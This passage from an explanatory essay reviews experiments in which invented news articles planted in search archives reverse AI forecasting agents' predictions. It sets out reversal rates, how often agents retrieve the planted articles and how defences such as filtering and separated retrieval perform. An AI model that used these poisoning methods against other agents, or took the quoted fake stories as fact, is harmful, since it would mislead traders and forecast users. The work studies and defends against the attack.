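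The balanced articles used as a control worsened the Brier score by 0.043, and articles against the forecaster's view worsened it by a further 0.145, so about three-quarters of the total damage to accuracy came from the slant. For comparison, *ForecastGym* found that switching between search services, without any attack, changed a model's Brier score by as much as 0.043, less than a third of the slant's effect.

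The balanced articles, also written by a language model, weren't entirely neutral because they contained news of their own. For a question about whether Tether, the company behind a widely used cryptocurrency, would become insolvent, the balanced article described subpoenas from two regulators and a shortfall of nearly $1 billion. A forecaster that believed this would have had good reason to raise its estimate. Subtracting the control may therefore understate how much false claims can move a forecast towards "yes".

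A single false article for "yes" reversed 56% of the basic forecaster's forecasts that had favored "no", and ten reversed 89%. Only 12% of forecasts switched sides between two identical runs, so the effect of one article is much larger than random variation. But the balanced control always used five articles, so it doesn't separate the effect of a single article's slant from the effect of extra reading as cleanly. When the search returned none of the false articles, the average change was close to zero, which is good evidence that the articles caused the reversals.

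### Forecasters that were already poor

None of these forecasters was good enough to rely on before the attack:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market prices on the same day | 0.074 |
| Always answering 15%, the share of events that happened | 0.127 |
| Basic version's model with no news | 0.159 |
| Calibrated version | 0.184 |
| Third forecaster | 0.226 |
| Basic version | 0.250 |

Reading genuine news made the basic version's Brier score much worse, raising it from 0.159 to 0.250. The news helped it tell likely events from unlikely ones slightly better, but also made its forecasts too high. Disconnecting the news archive would have improved the Brier score and stopped the attack.

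The comparison with market prices shows how much better the traders forecast, but not whether they would have resisted the false articles, because nobody tried to deceive them.

The calibrated version was more accurate than the basic version but no more resistant to false news. Articles favoring "yes" moved its forecasts by 0.22 more than balanced articles did, compared with 0.18 for the basic version. It kept only the most relevant articles, and an article invented to answer a question is highly relevant to it. On average, 3.7 of the five articles it kept were false, compared with 4.1 of ten for the basic version.

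Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models might be more sceptical.

### Newer models and a single article

Zhang and Stadie tested five recent models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. They asked 183 questions about changes in share prices over periods of up to five days. Another 308 yes-or-no questions about sport, politics and economic data came from ForecastBench, Polymarket and Kalshi.

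They first placed one false article at the top of the five news passages that a forecaster read before answering. This forced placement shows what happens once a forecaster has read the article, leaving aside whether its search would have found it. The main results combine three of the models for stocks and four for the prediction-market questions:

| | Stock questions | Prediction-market questions |
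|---|---|---|
| Opposed forecasts that reversed, with the false article | 82% | 74% |
| Opposed forecasts that reversed, without it | 17% | 5% |
| Decisions that changed, with the false article | 64% | 52% |
| Decisions that changed, with a genuine article instead | 22% | 17% |

The second row shows how often forecasts reverse when no false article is present. This rate is higher for stocks because many of those forecasts are close to zero, so random variation between runs can turn a small expected gain into a small expected loss. Near-zero forecasts don't explain the main result, because a false article still reversed 76% of forecasts on 83 questions where the original forecast was large enough for a trader to act on.

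The last two rows use a different measure because with a genuine article, no manipulator is trying to move the forecast in a particular direction. For stocks, a decision is "up", "down" or "too small to act on". For yes-or-no questions, it is whether the forecast is above or below 50%. Zhang and Stadie conclude that about a third of the effect comes from receiving a new document and the rest from the invented claim.

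The control shows that extra reading can't explain most of the changes. But the genuine articles may have been less newsworthy than the false ones. They were reports from the same period that the system hadn't already retrieved, whereas the researchers used a false stock article only if it had moved another model's forecast in the intended direction. One false article reported that an American regulator had fined Disney $2.5 billion. A true report of such a fine should also move a forecast, and might move it just as far. The experiment therefore shows that models change their forecasts in response to invented news, but not whether they respond more strongly to it than to equally dramatic true news.

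More recent models weren't consistently harder to mislead than the small ones. On stock questions, reversal rates ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. On the other questions, the four models tested all had rates between 73% and 77%, and the subject mattered more than the model. A false article reversed 51% of opposed forecasts about sport and 88% of those about politics.

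Models have difficulty detecting false news partly because real news can be just as unfamiliar to them. Zhang and Stadie showed four of the models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models classified 98% of the false articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine passages. Since one passage in five was false, only about 35% of the passages they classified as fabricated actually were.

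However, the models identified the false passage 94% of the time when the researchers told them that exactly one of the five was false. A forecaster doesn't normally get that hint. When the system searched once, it cited the invented event in its written reasoning as a reason for the forecast in 95% of cases and questioned whether the event had happened in only 6%.

Agents can also fail when they have unrestricted access to accurate pages. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested leading models on factual questions in an artificial collection of web pages. One false item at the top of the search results caused accuracy to collapse, yet the agents made about as many searches as usual and remained highly confident. The questions did not involve forecasting, but the result suggests that a model given more chances to check a claim won't necessarily use them.

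### When the system does its own searching

An attack succeeds outside a forced test only if the forecaster finds the article. In a second set of tests, Zhang and Stadie added the false article to the archive and let each system search as usual. One system searched once and made one forecast. The other two were reconstructions of systems that companies use:

- The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, has ten agents that search separately. A supervisor reviews their forecasts and can replace the average with its own.
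- The Grok system, from xAI, averages eight separate forecasts.

The table gives the share of runs in which each system found the article, followed by the share of all opposed forecasts that reversed, whether or not the system had found it:

| | Stocks | Sport | Politics | Economic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 17%, 33% | 23%, 16% | 33%, 31% | 28%, 30% |
| AIA reconstruction | 88%, 33% | 88%, 22% | 98%, 63% | 89%, 46% |
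| Grok reconstruction | 90%, 41% | 85%, 26% | 97%, 74% | 83%, 57% |

On stocks, the single search and the AIA reconstruction had the same reversal rate for different reasons. The single search usually missed the false article, so most of its reversals were random variation. Across all stock questions, 20% of its opposed forecasts reversed when it missed the article and 76% when it found it. The AIA reconstruction found the article in 88% of runs, so the article probably caused most of its reversals.

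A wider search therefore exposed the forecaster to more false news, though each agent also read more genuine news. With the article forced into its search results, the AIA reconstruction reversed 54% of opposed stock forecasts, while the systems that searched once reversed 80%. The choice of model made a larger difference. When both reconstructions used Grok 4.20 on stock questions, they reversed more than 90% of opposed forecasts.

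In 29% of the forced runs, the AIA supervisor wrote that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the agents' average only if it was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. A trader with similar doubts could have acted on them with a small bet. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor replaced the average 15 times in 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards the false article.

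The agents may have found the article so often partly because the archives were small, with roughly 3,000 to 4,500 short passages each. Ten agents, each making up to six searches that returned five passages, could retrieve up to 300 passages, including repeats, which is as much as a tenth of some archives. On the open web, a new article would compete with far more material.

Archive size can't be the whole explanation, because Lu and Zhang's forecasters searched a much larger archive and still retrieved 84% of the false articles. But in both studies the false article was always in the archive. Outside the laboratory, a search service would first have to find and index it, which takes time and might not happen. The reconstructions also lacked the companies' own search and ranking systems, so the figures in the table don't show how often the attacks would succeed against the real products.

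### Accuracy that follows the manipulator's guess

For the stock questions, Zhang and Stadie also checked whether the forecasts got the direction of the price change right. With one false article placed in front of each forecaster, average accuracy hardly changed:

| | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 183 | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Article's direction was wrong | 87 | 50.4% | 14.9% |
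| Article's direction was right | 96 | 45.6% | 86.0% |

The rise in the first row could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 12. The other two rows show a much larger effect. About 85% of forecasts followed the article's direction when it was wrong (hence the 14.9% accuracy), and 86% did when it was right. Before the attack, only about 48% of forecasts agreed with the manipulator's chosen direction.

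The forecaster's average accuracy therefore depends on how often the manipulator is right. Suppose this happens a share r of the time and the rates in the table stay the same. Accuracy in per cent is then:

- Without the article: 45.6r + 50.4(1 − r)
- With the article: 86.0r + 14.9(1 − r)

These are equal when 40.4r = 35.5(1 − r), so the break-even point is r = 0.47. In the experiment, the directions turned out to be right on 96 of 183 questions, or 52%. That was enough to keep average accuracy from falling, but a less fortunate manipulator would have lowered it:

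| How often the manipulator is right | Accuracy without the article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% | 26% |
| 30% | 49% | 36% |
| 47% | 48% | 48% |
| 60% | 48% | 58% |
| 90% | 46% | 79% |

Someone who wants people to expect an unlikely event will usually be wrong. A manipulator who had promoted "yes" on all of Lu and Zhang's questions would have been right 15% of the time, as in the first row. The last row could describe an insider whose lies happen to support the correct outcome. Both rows are only illustrations, because the rates come from stock questions and might differ elsewhere.

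Unchanged average accuracy isn't evidence that these forecasters are robust, because they started out about as accurate as a coin toss and had almost no skill to lose. Replacing every forecast with a coin toss would have left their average about the same, but it would make a skilled forecaster less accurate.

Suppose instead that a forecaster is right 70% of the time and a manipulator chooses his directions at random. Half the right forecasts and half the wrong ones will oppose him. If a false article reverses 82% of opposed forecasts and leaves 90% of the others on his side, as in the forced stock test, the forecasts that end up right are:

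- Right, and already on his side: 35% × 0.90 = 31.5%
- Right, but opposed to him: 35% × 0.18 = 6.3%
- Wrong, and opposed to him: 15% × 0.82 = 12.3%
- Wrong, and already on his side: 15% × 0.10 = 1.5%

The total is about 52%, so the attack removes nearly all of the forecaster's skill. This fits the garbling argument that false reports unrelated to the outcome can't improve a forecast that already uses its evidence well.

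Average accuracy also doesn't show what happens to someone who trades on the forecasts. She makes the trades the manipulator wants, and because he can predict which way she will trade, he can buy before she does, even if he knows nothing about the company. Measuring the size of mistakes did show some harm, as the average error in the predicted return grew by 0.27 percentage points.

Zhang and Stadie found a similar pattern on ForecastBench questions about 37 other stock listings. Overall accuracy rose from 54.8% to 56.3%. Accuracy fell from 51.2% to 26.7% when the article was wrong and rose from 58.5% to 87.6% when it was right. This confirmation is useful because the researchers didn't write the questions, although they did write the articles and build the forecasters.

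The results for average accuracy are less certain than they would be with 183 independent questions. All 183 original stock questions came from four two-week periods of news, and share prices often rise and fall together. The published intervals assume the questions are independent, so they may be too narrow. The large changes within the right and wrong groups are harder to attribute to chance.

An attack is also unusually hard to detect from average accuracy on stock questions, because even a manipulator who is guessing will be right about half the time. On the prediction-market questions, the false articles usually supported the outcome that was priced as less likely. If market prices were reasonably accurate, those articles would have been wrong more often than right, and accuracy should have fallen. The published split between right and wrong articles covers only stocks.

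### Two false articles that disagree

Manipulators with opposite aims can cancel each other out in a market. Under Hanson's formula, if one buys 1,000 yes shares and another buys 1,000 no shares, the price ends where it started, whoever trades first. Zhang and Stadie tested whether two opposing false articles would similarly make an AI forecaster more cautious.

The experiment used 41 stock questions, each with one invented article suggesting a rise and another suggesting a fall. A forecast counted as "no call" if it predicted a change too small to act on, such as less than 1.5% over five days for a single stock. The share of no calls was 68% without false articles, 30% with one, and 31% with both.

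The forecasts therefore stayed large, with the typical one almost twice the size it had been without any false news. But they followed the first manipulator's article only 44% of the time when the opposing article appeared after it, compared with 86% when it appeared alone. Among forecasts that had originally opposed the first manipulator, 41% still reversed, well above the 17% floor.

In one example, a forecaster read two false articles, one saying that Texas Instruments had won an $18.5 billion supply contract with Apple and the other that the government was suing Texas Instruments for price-fixing. The forecaster predicted a 4.0% rise over five days when the contract article came first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit article came first, compared with a 0.6% rise when it read neither. The order had a smaller effect on average. Moving an article from first to second reduced the share of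 forecasts that followed it from 44% to 35%.

The models' written reasoning mentioned the contradiction in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 explanations expressed uncertainty about the direction. The AIA reconstruction did somewhat better because some of its agents chose opposite sides, so their forecasts partly cancelled out when averaged. It still predicted "no" less often than it had without false news (61% versus 76%).

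The instructions required a single number and did not allow the models to refuse, so a forecaster could express doubt only by predicting a small change. Two dramatic reports might also justify expecting a large move without knowing its direction, which a single number can't convey. A yes-or-no question would be a better test, because a forecaster could answer 50%. But the required format doesn't explain why changing the order of the same two articles could turn a large expected gain into a large expected loss.

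### What a frozen archive leaves out

Both teams used fixed collections of old news, so nobody who wrote that news had seen the false articles or could respond to them. If a real website reported a $2.5 billion fine, Disney or the regulator could deny it, and journalists could call them and publish corrections.

This probably makes the attacks seem longer-lasting than they would be against well-known companies. A denial might arrive too late for a one-day stock forecast, but Lu and Zhang dated their articles between 1 and 20 days before the forecast, which would often leave time for a denial. False news about obscure subjects might draw no denial. Neither experiment can show how quickly corrections would reach an AI forecaster, or whether they would change its forecasts.

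The effect was also weaker for longer-range forecasts. On the ForecastBench stock questions, one article reversed 72% of opposed forecasts about the next seven days and 54% of those about the next thirty. That could be sensible, since one piece of news may matter less to a share price over a longer period.

The quality of the articles could make the measured effect on forecasts too high or too low. Lu and Zhang's small model sometimes wrote stories with obvious mistakes, such as a team's record for a season that hadn't started, and better stories might have moved forecasts further. Zhang and Stadie screened their articles, and a person read every one before use. Their results could overstate the effect of false news published in a hurry, which might not be checked as carefully.

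A live test would answer some of these questions, but Zhang and Stadie decided against one because it would have meant publishing false financial news on the open web, where people as well as machines could act on it.

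## What could take the place of counterparties

A trader who notices a wrong price can bet against it and earn money if she is right. When planted news misleads an AI forecaster, someone or something else has to notice the error and change the forecast, and needs a reason to do so. Researchers have mostly tested ways to notice or exclude false articles, and have done much less work on who would be rewarded for correcting a forecast.

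### Doubt inside the model

The simplest substitute would be a model that recognises false news. In Zhang and Stadie's detection test, models flagged 98% of false passages but also 46% of genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every false passage and 68% of genuine ones. GLM-5.3 Flash distinguished them better, flagging 92% of false passages and 20% of genuine ones.

Even a 20% false-positive rate is too high if false news is rare. If 1% of 10,000 articles were false, GLM-5.3 Flash would flag about 92 of the 100 false articles and about 1,970 genuine ones. A person checking the flagged articles would have to read about 22 to find each false one.

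Larger models don't reliably solve the problem. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave invented news about 15 American companies to a stock-trading agent running on a small model, GPT-4o-mini. The news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time on average. The larger GPT-4o was less affected by some kinds of false news, but invented facts still changed 93% of its decisions, and GPT-5, a reasoning model, did no better. These rates count any change in the action or the number of shares, including changes a manipulator wouldn't want, so they aren't directly comparable with Zhang and Stadie's reversal rates.

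A model can also flag doubtful evidence without acting on it, as the supervisor in the AIA reconstruction usually did. Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that automatically gives less weight to an event reported by a single source, though they haven't tested it. The supervisor noted weak sourcing in only 29% of the runs with a forced false article, so the rule would miss the rest. It would also discount genuine exclusives, which start with a single source too.

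### Ten agents and one false story

The AIA reconstruction resisted a forced false article better than a single call to the same models. The article reversed 54% of the stock forecasts it opposed, compared with 80% for a single call. Most of this improvement came from reading more news, and little came from combining ten opinions. The false article changed 60% of decisions in a single call, 39% for one AIA agent and 34% after the system combined all ten. Each agent read about 22 passages instead of five, so the false one was a smaller part of its evidence. But this wider search also found the false article in 88% of runs.

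Averaging removes only the errors that agents don't share. Suppose each agent's error has variance V, and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of N agents is then

V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

and the agents are worth as much as this number of independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This number stays below 1/ρ however many agents the operator adds. If all of them read the same false article and believe it, ρ is high and averaging their forecasts does little to reduce the error.

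In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured this correlation at 0.70 among AI traders that used the same model. Ten such traders were therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth hardly more. Simulated markets with 5 to 40 of these traders answered 66% to 70% of questions correctly, compared with 70% for a single agent. Mixing different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, which made ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones.

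Much of the correlation came from preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. In one family of models it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80, and in a larger version from 0.47 to 0.75. Begin and colleagues used quiz questions about common misconceptions, which may have exaggerated the correlation, and they tested mostly small models. But their agents didn't search for news. Forecasting agents that retrieve the same articles have another reason to make the same mistakes, and mixing models wouldn't remove it.

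Letting agents debate doesn't necessarily help either. In Wang and Saxena's tests, false news changed 74% of decisions when agents debated, but only 9% in a hierarchical design. The false story reached the intermediate agents in both designs. Where the attack failed, the agent that made the final trade had declined to act on the story.

That result is encouraging, but an agent that rarely changes its position would also look robust. In *TradeTrap* (2025), false news still drove one trading agent's decisions, but its returns stayed stable because the structure of the system limited the damage. A more flexible agent's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 4.34 to 3.20. An operator could similarly limit how far one article can move a forecast, but the limit would also apply to true news.

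### Filtering and separating the news

Operators can also filter or divide the articles before the model uses them to forecast. Zhang and Stadie tested filtering, in which the model checks each passage separately and removes those it flags as fabricated. They also tested separated retrieval, which divides the archive into eight parts, makes a forecast from each part and reports the median. A single false article is in only one part, so it can distort only one of the eight forecasts.

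| | Filtering | Separated retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed forecasts that reversed, no defence | 74% | 82% |
| Opposed forecasts that reversed, with the defence | 23% | 14% |
| Decisions the defence changed when nobody was attacking | 27% | 21% |
| Decisions that changed when the undefended system ran twice | 18% | 9% |

Both defences reduced reversals to about the level that random variation produces. On ForecastBench questions, filtering also eliminated the 25-point loss of accuracy caused by articles that pointed the wrong way. The figures for separated retrieval overstate its benefit, though, because the 82% comes from supplying the false article for all eight forecasts. When systems ran their own searches on ForecastBench questions, separating retrieval cut reversals from 22% to 14%.

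Part of the apparent harm is random variation, as the last row of the table shows. Filtering itself changed about 9% of decisions, and separation changed about 12%. Filtering also discarded 34% of genuine passages, and 47% of the fresh genuine articles added as a test. Only 37% of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on remained so and kept the same direction. Separation discards nothing, but it reduced the response to a fresh genuine article by about a third, because a real scoop also appears in only one part of the archive.

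Neither defence measurably reduced accuracy when nobody was attacking. This is weak reassurance, since these stock forecasters had little accuracy to lose.

Using both defences together took 48 model calls per forecast instead of one. The combination discarded 39% of genuine passages and changed 29% of decisions, whereas rerunning the undefended system changed 9% of decisions. It also requires the operator to own the archive, because a system that searches the open web can't divide the web into parts.

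Lu and Zhang tried other defences on their basic forecaster. Restricting it to the 2,000 most frequent publishers cut reversals from 74% to 14%, about the level of random variation, and barely changed its Brier score when there was no attack. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median reduced the effect of a single false article almost as much. It also improved the no-attack score from 0.250 to 0.222, because the forecaster had tended to raise its estimate when it read more articles. Another filter removed unusually predictable text, as machine-written text often is. It caught every false article but also removed 5% of genuine ones.

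In both studies, attackers who adapted weakened each of these defences.

### AI traders on the other side

An AI trading system can lose money when false news misleads it, so other people can profit by betting against it. The brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts in 2026. In Hanson and Oprea's terms, a misled agent resembles a noise trader, because its owner's losses reward informed traders.

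This works less well if many agents make the same mistake. In Wang and Saxena's tests, the agent committed about $16,000 of its $20,000 when a false story fooled it. A thousand identical agents that read the same story could put $16 million on one side of the market, and informed traders would need enough capital to take the other side.

AI agents might still be useful counterparties if some of them avoided the error. Begin and colleagues tested this by instructing some of their ten agents to bet against the truth. Each agent kept its winnings from one question to the next, so accurate agents gained influence. The questions had two possible answers, so guessing would get half of them right:

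| Hostile agents out of ten | Correct in a market | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 74% |
| 5 | 59% | 67% |
| 8 | 59% | 50% |
| 9 | 60% | 44% |

The market did clearly better only with nine hostile agents. In another test, the hostile agents skipped trades if the price already strongly favoured the right answer, and accuracy in that market rose from 58% to 75%. Begin and colleagues connect this result to Hanson's argument that manipulation can improve accuracy, but it doesn't test that argument well. Hanson's manipulator keeps trading, and his losses reward people who find new information. The hostile agents in this test did less damage because their rule made them trade less.

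A good counterparty also has to work out why a price has moved. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) studied whether AI traders can do this. Three traders received different facts that together determined what a contract was worth. The median price of the correct outcome was almost 1 in the two easiest puzzles, 0.73 in a harder one, and 0.50 in the hardest, which is no better than a guess.

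In the hardest puzzle, the contract pays if exactly two of three facts are true, and each trader sees two of them. Suppose all three are true and the price starts at 50 cents:

1. The first trader sees that the second and third facts are true. The contract will pay only if the fact he can't see is false, so he leaves the price at 50 cents. This shows the others that he didn't see two false facts, because he would then have known that the contract was worthless.
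2. The second trader sees the first and third facts. If the third were false, she could now infer that the second was true, and she would know exactly what the contract was worth. She leaves the price alone, which shows that the third fact is true.
3. The third trader already knows that the first two facts are true. He can now infer that all three are, so he should sell until the price reaches zero.

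Newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) did better on the three easier puzzles, but no better on the hardest. Their failures on that puzzle were less misleading, because prices more often stayed near 50 cents instead of settling on the wrong answer. Real markets are harder in some ways, because nobody tells traders what kinds of information the others have.

Adding many AI traders may matter less than attracting a few good ones. Galanis cites a field study in which informed traders were a small minority, and markets that included them produced better forecasts.

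There is little evidence yet that AI agents are good traders. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), which replays past prediction markets, a language-model agent traded aggressively and lost heavily when contracts settled. An agent that traded at random lost less, mainly because it traded less. *Prediction Arena* (2026) is a better test because models trade real money on live markets, where they can't look up the outcomes and have to find errors that other traders have missed.

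### Comparing forecasts with prices

The operator of an AI forecaster could also benefit from the counterparties in a market by comparing the AI's forecasts with market prices. Lu and Zhang recommend monitoring forecasts against markets or human crowds but haven't tested this.

Six cases where false articles had especially large effects suggest that comparing the forecast with the market price would catch some serious errors. In these cases, the forecast was within 25 points of the market price before the attack and at least 68 points away afterwards, so an alarm set at 30 points would have caught all six without any false alarms beforehand. The alarm would probably do much worse in general, because five articles for "yes" raised this forecaster's estimates by only 22 points on average. Its forecasts without an attack were also much too high, which would set off false alarms.

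It's also unclear what the operator should do when the alarm goes off. Market prices in this study were far more accurate than any of the AI forecasters, so anyone who could see the price would have done better to use it. AI forecasts are most useful for questions that have no market, where there is no price to compare them with.

### When forecasts and prices copy each other

A market price is a good check on an AI forecast only if the two contain different information. Paleka and colleagues point out that an AI system may match human forecasters because it copied their forecasts from its training data or search results, which would make the comparison circular. Traders can also rely on the AI's forecasts, which makes the price less independent of them.

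A simple hypothetical model shows how this could hide an attack. Suppose the AI and the traders would both be right without false news. A planted article then adds 60 points to the probability that the AI would give from the news alone. The AI gives weight v to the market price and the rest to the news. The traders give weight w to the AI's forecast and the rest to their own information. Once both have finished adjusting, the errors in percentage points are:

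- AI forecast: 60 × (1 − v) / (1 − vw)
- Market price: w times the AI's error

| Weight the AI gives the price (v) | Weight traders give the AI (w) | AI's error | Price's error | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 32 | 28 | 3 |

Copying the price helps the AI as long as the traders don't copy the AI. In the last row, the AI and the traders rely almost entirely on each other and nearly agree on a forecast that is about 30 points wrong, so an alarm based on the gap between the AI's forecast and the price would never go off.

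Paleka and colleagues propose judging AI forecasters by how much more accurate they are than the human crowd. A system that only copies the market price is no more accurate than the crowd, even if its Brier score is excellent. They also recommend live trading for profit as a final test. An operator could make the comparison with market prices more informative by recording the AI's forecast before the AI sees any prices, and by withholding that forecast from traders until the operator has recorded the market price.

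### Letting people bet against the forecaster

A more direct solution is to give the AI forecaster its own counterparties. Its operator could use Hanson's formula to open a market with the AI's forecast as the starting price, and let people or rival AI systems trade.

On Lu and Zhang's question about Tether's insolvency, the market price was 9%, and false articles raised the basic forecaster's estimate from 15% to 95%. Suppose 9% was right and the operator set b at $100. A trader who knew the right probability could spend $236 to bring the price down from 95% to 9%, for an expected profit of $243. Correcting the original 15% forecast would have earned her an expected profit of only $1.61. The operator would therefore pay mostly for correcting large errors.

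The opening forecast might still influence the final price. Galanis started markets at 30, 50 and 70 cents and found no detectable effect on average, but the opening price did have an effect in the hardest puzzle. Traders may therefore be least able to correct a misled AI's opening forecast when their information is hard to combine.

A worse problem is that whoever planted the article knows it is false before anyone else does. He could collect the $243 himself, so the market would pay people to mislead the forecaster. To prevent this, the operator would need to know who was trading and be able to take back their profits, as Kalshi could when it disciplined Santos. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of market against planted news.

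Paying people to check articles would avoid the need for a market. Zhang and Stadie suggest tracing each forecast to the passages that determined it, so a checker could focus on the most influential one. In the earlier hypothetical example, if an improvement of 0.001 in the Brier score is worth $1, finding out whether each report is genuine is worth about $73, which could pay for a phone call to the company. But the operator would have to expect planted reports, and anyone paid for each fake they found would have a reason to plant some.

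### The case for optimism

These experiments may understate how well operators could defend their systems, because each defence had to work at the moment of the forecast. An operator could also check stories later. For example, a week after the false report about Disney's fine, it could check whether the fine existed and stop using the site that reported it. The operator would learn more about the site this way than by scoring the forecast alone, since a false story about a share price points in the right direction about half the time. Later checks wouldn't help against a site that had never published anything before.

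Neither Zhang and Stadie nor Lu and Zhang tested this kind of learning. Galanis gave AI traders a summary of what had affected accuracy and profits in 1,772 earlier markets, and it didn't help them combine information. But the summary was general advice, and a list of sources that had published false stories might be more useful.

Verifying publishers is also promising. Because models ignore publishers' names, the check has to happen outside the model, for example through signed news feeds or verified web domains. Lu and Zhang tested a list of approved names but not these stronger checks. Even a verified publisher can publish false stories, as Seeking Alpha did.

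Some operators can probably afford more checking. Zhang and Stadie paid about 26 cents for each run of the AIA reconstruction, compared with 0.3 cents for a single search. An operator could spend some of the extra money confirming the most important claim instead of searching more widely. This would work best for public events such as fines and bankruptcies. It would have helped little with Santos's travel plans, which only he could confirm.
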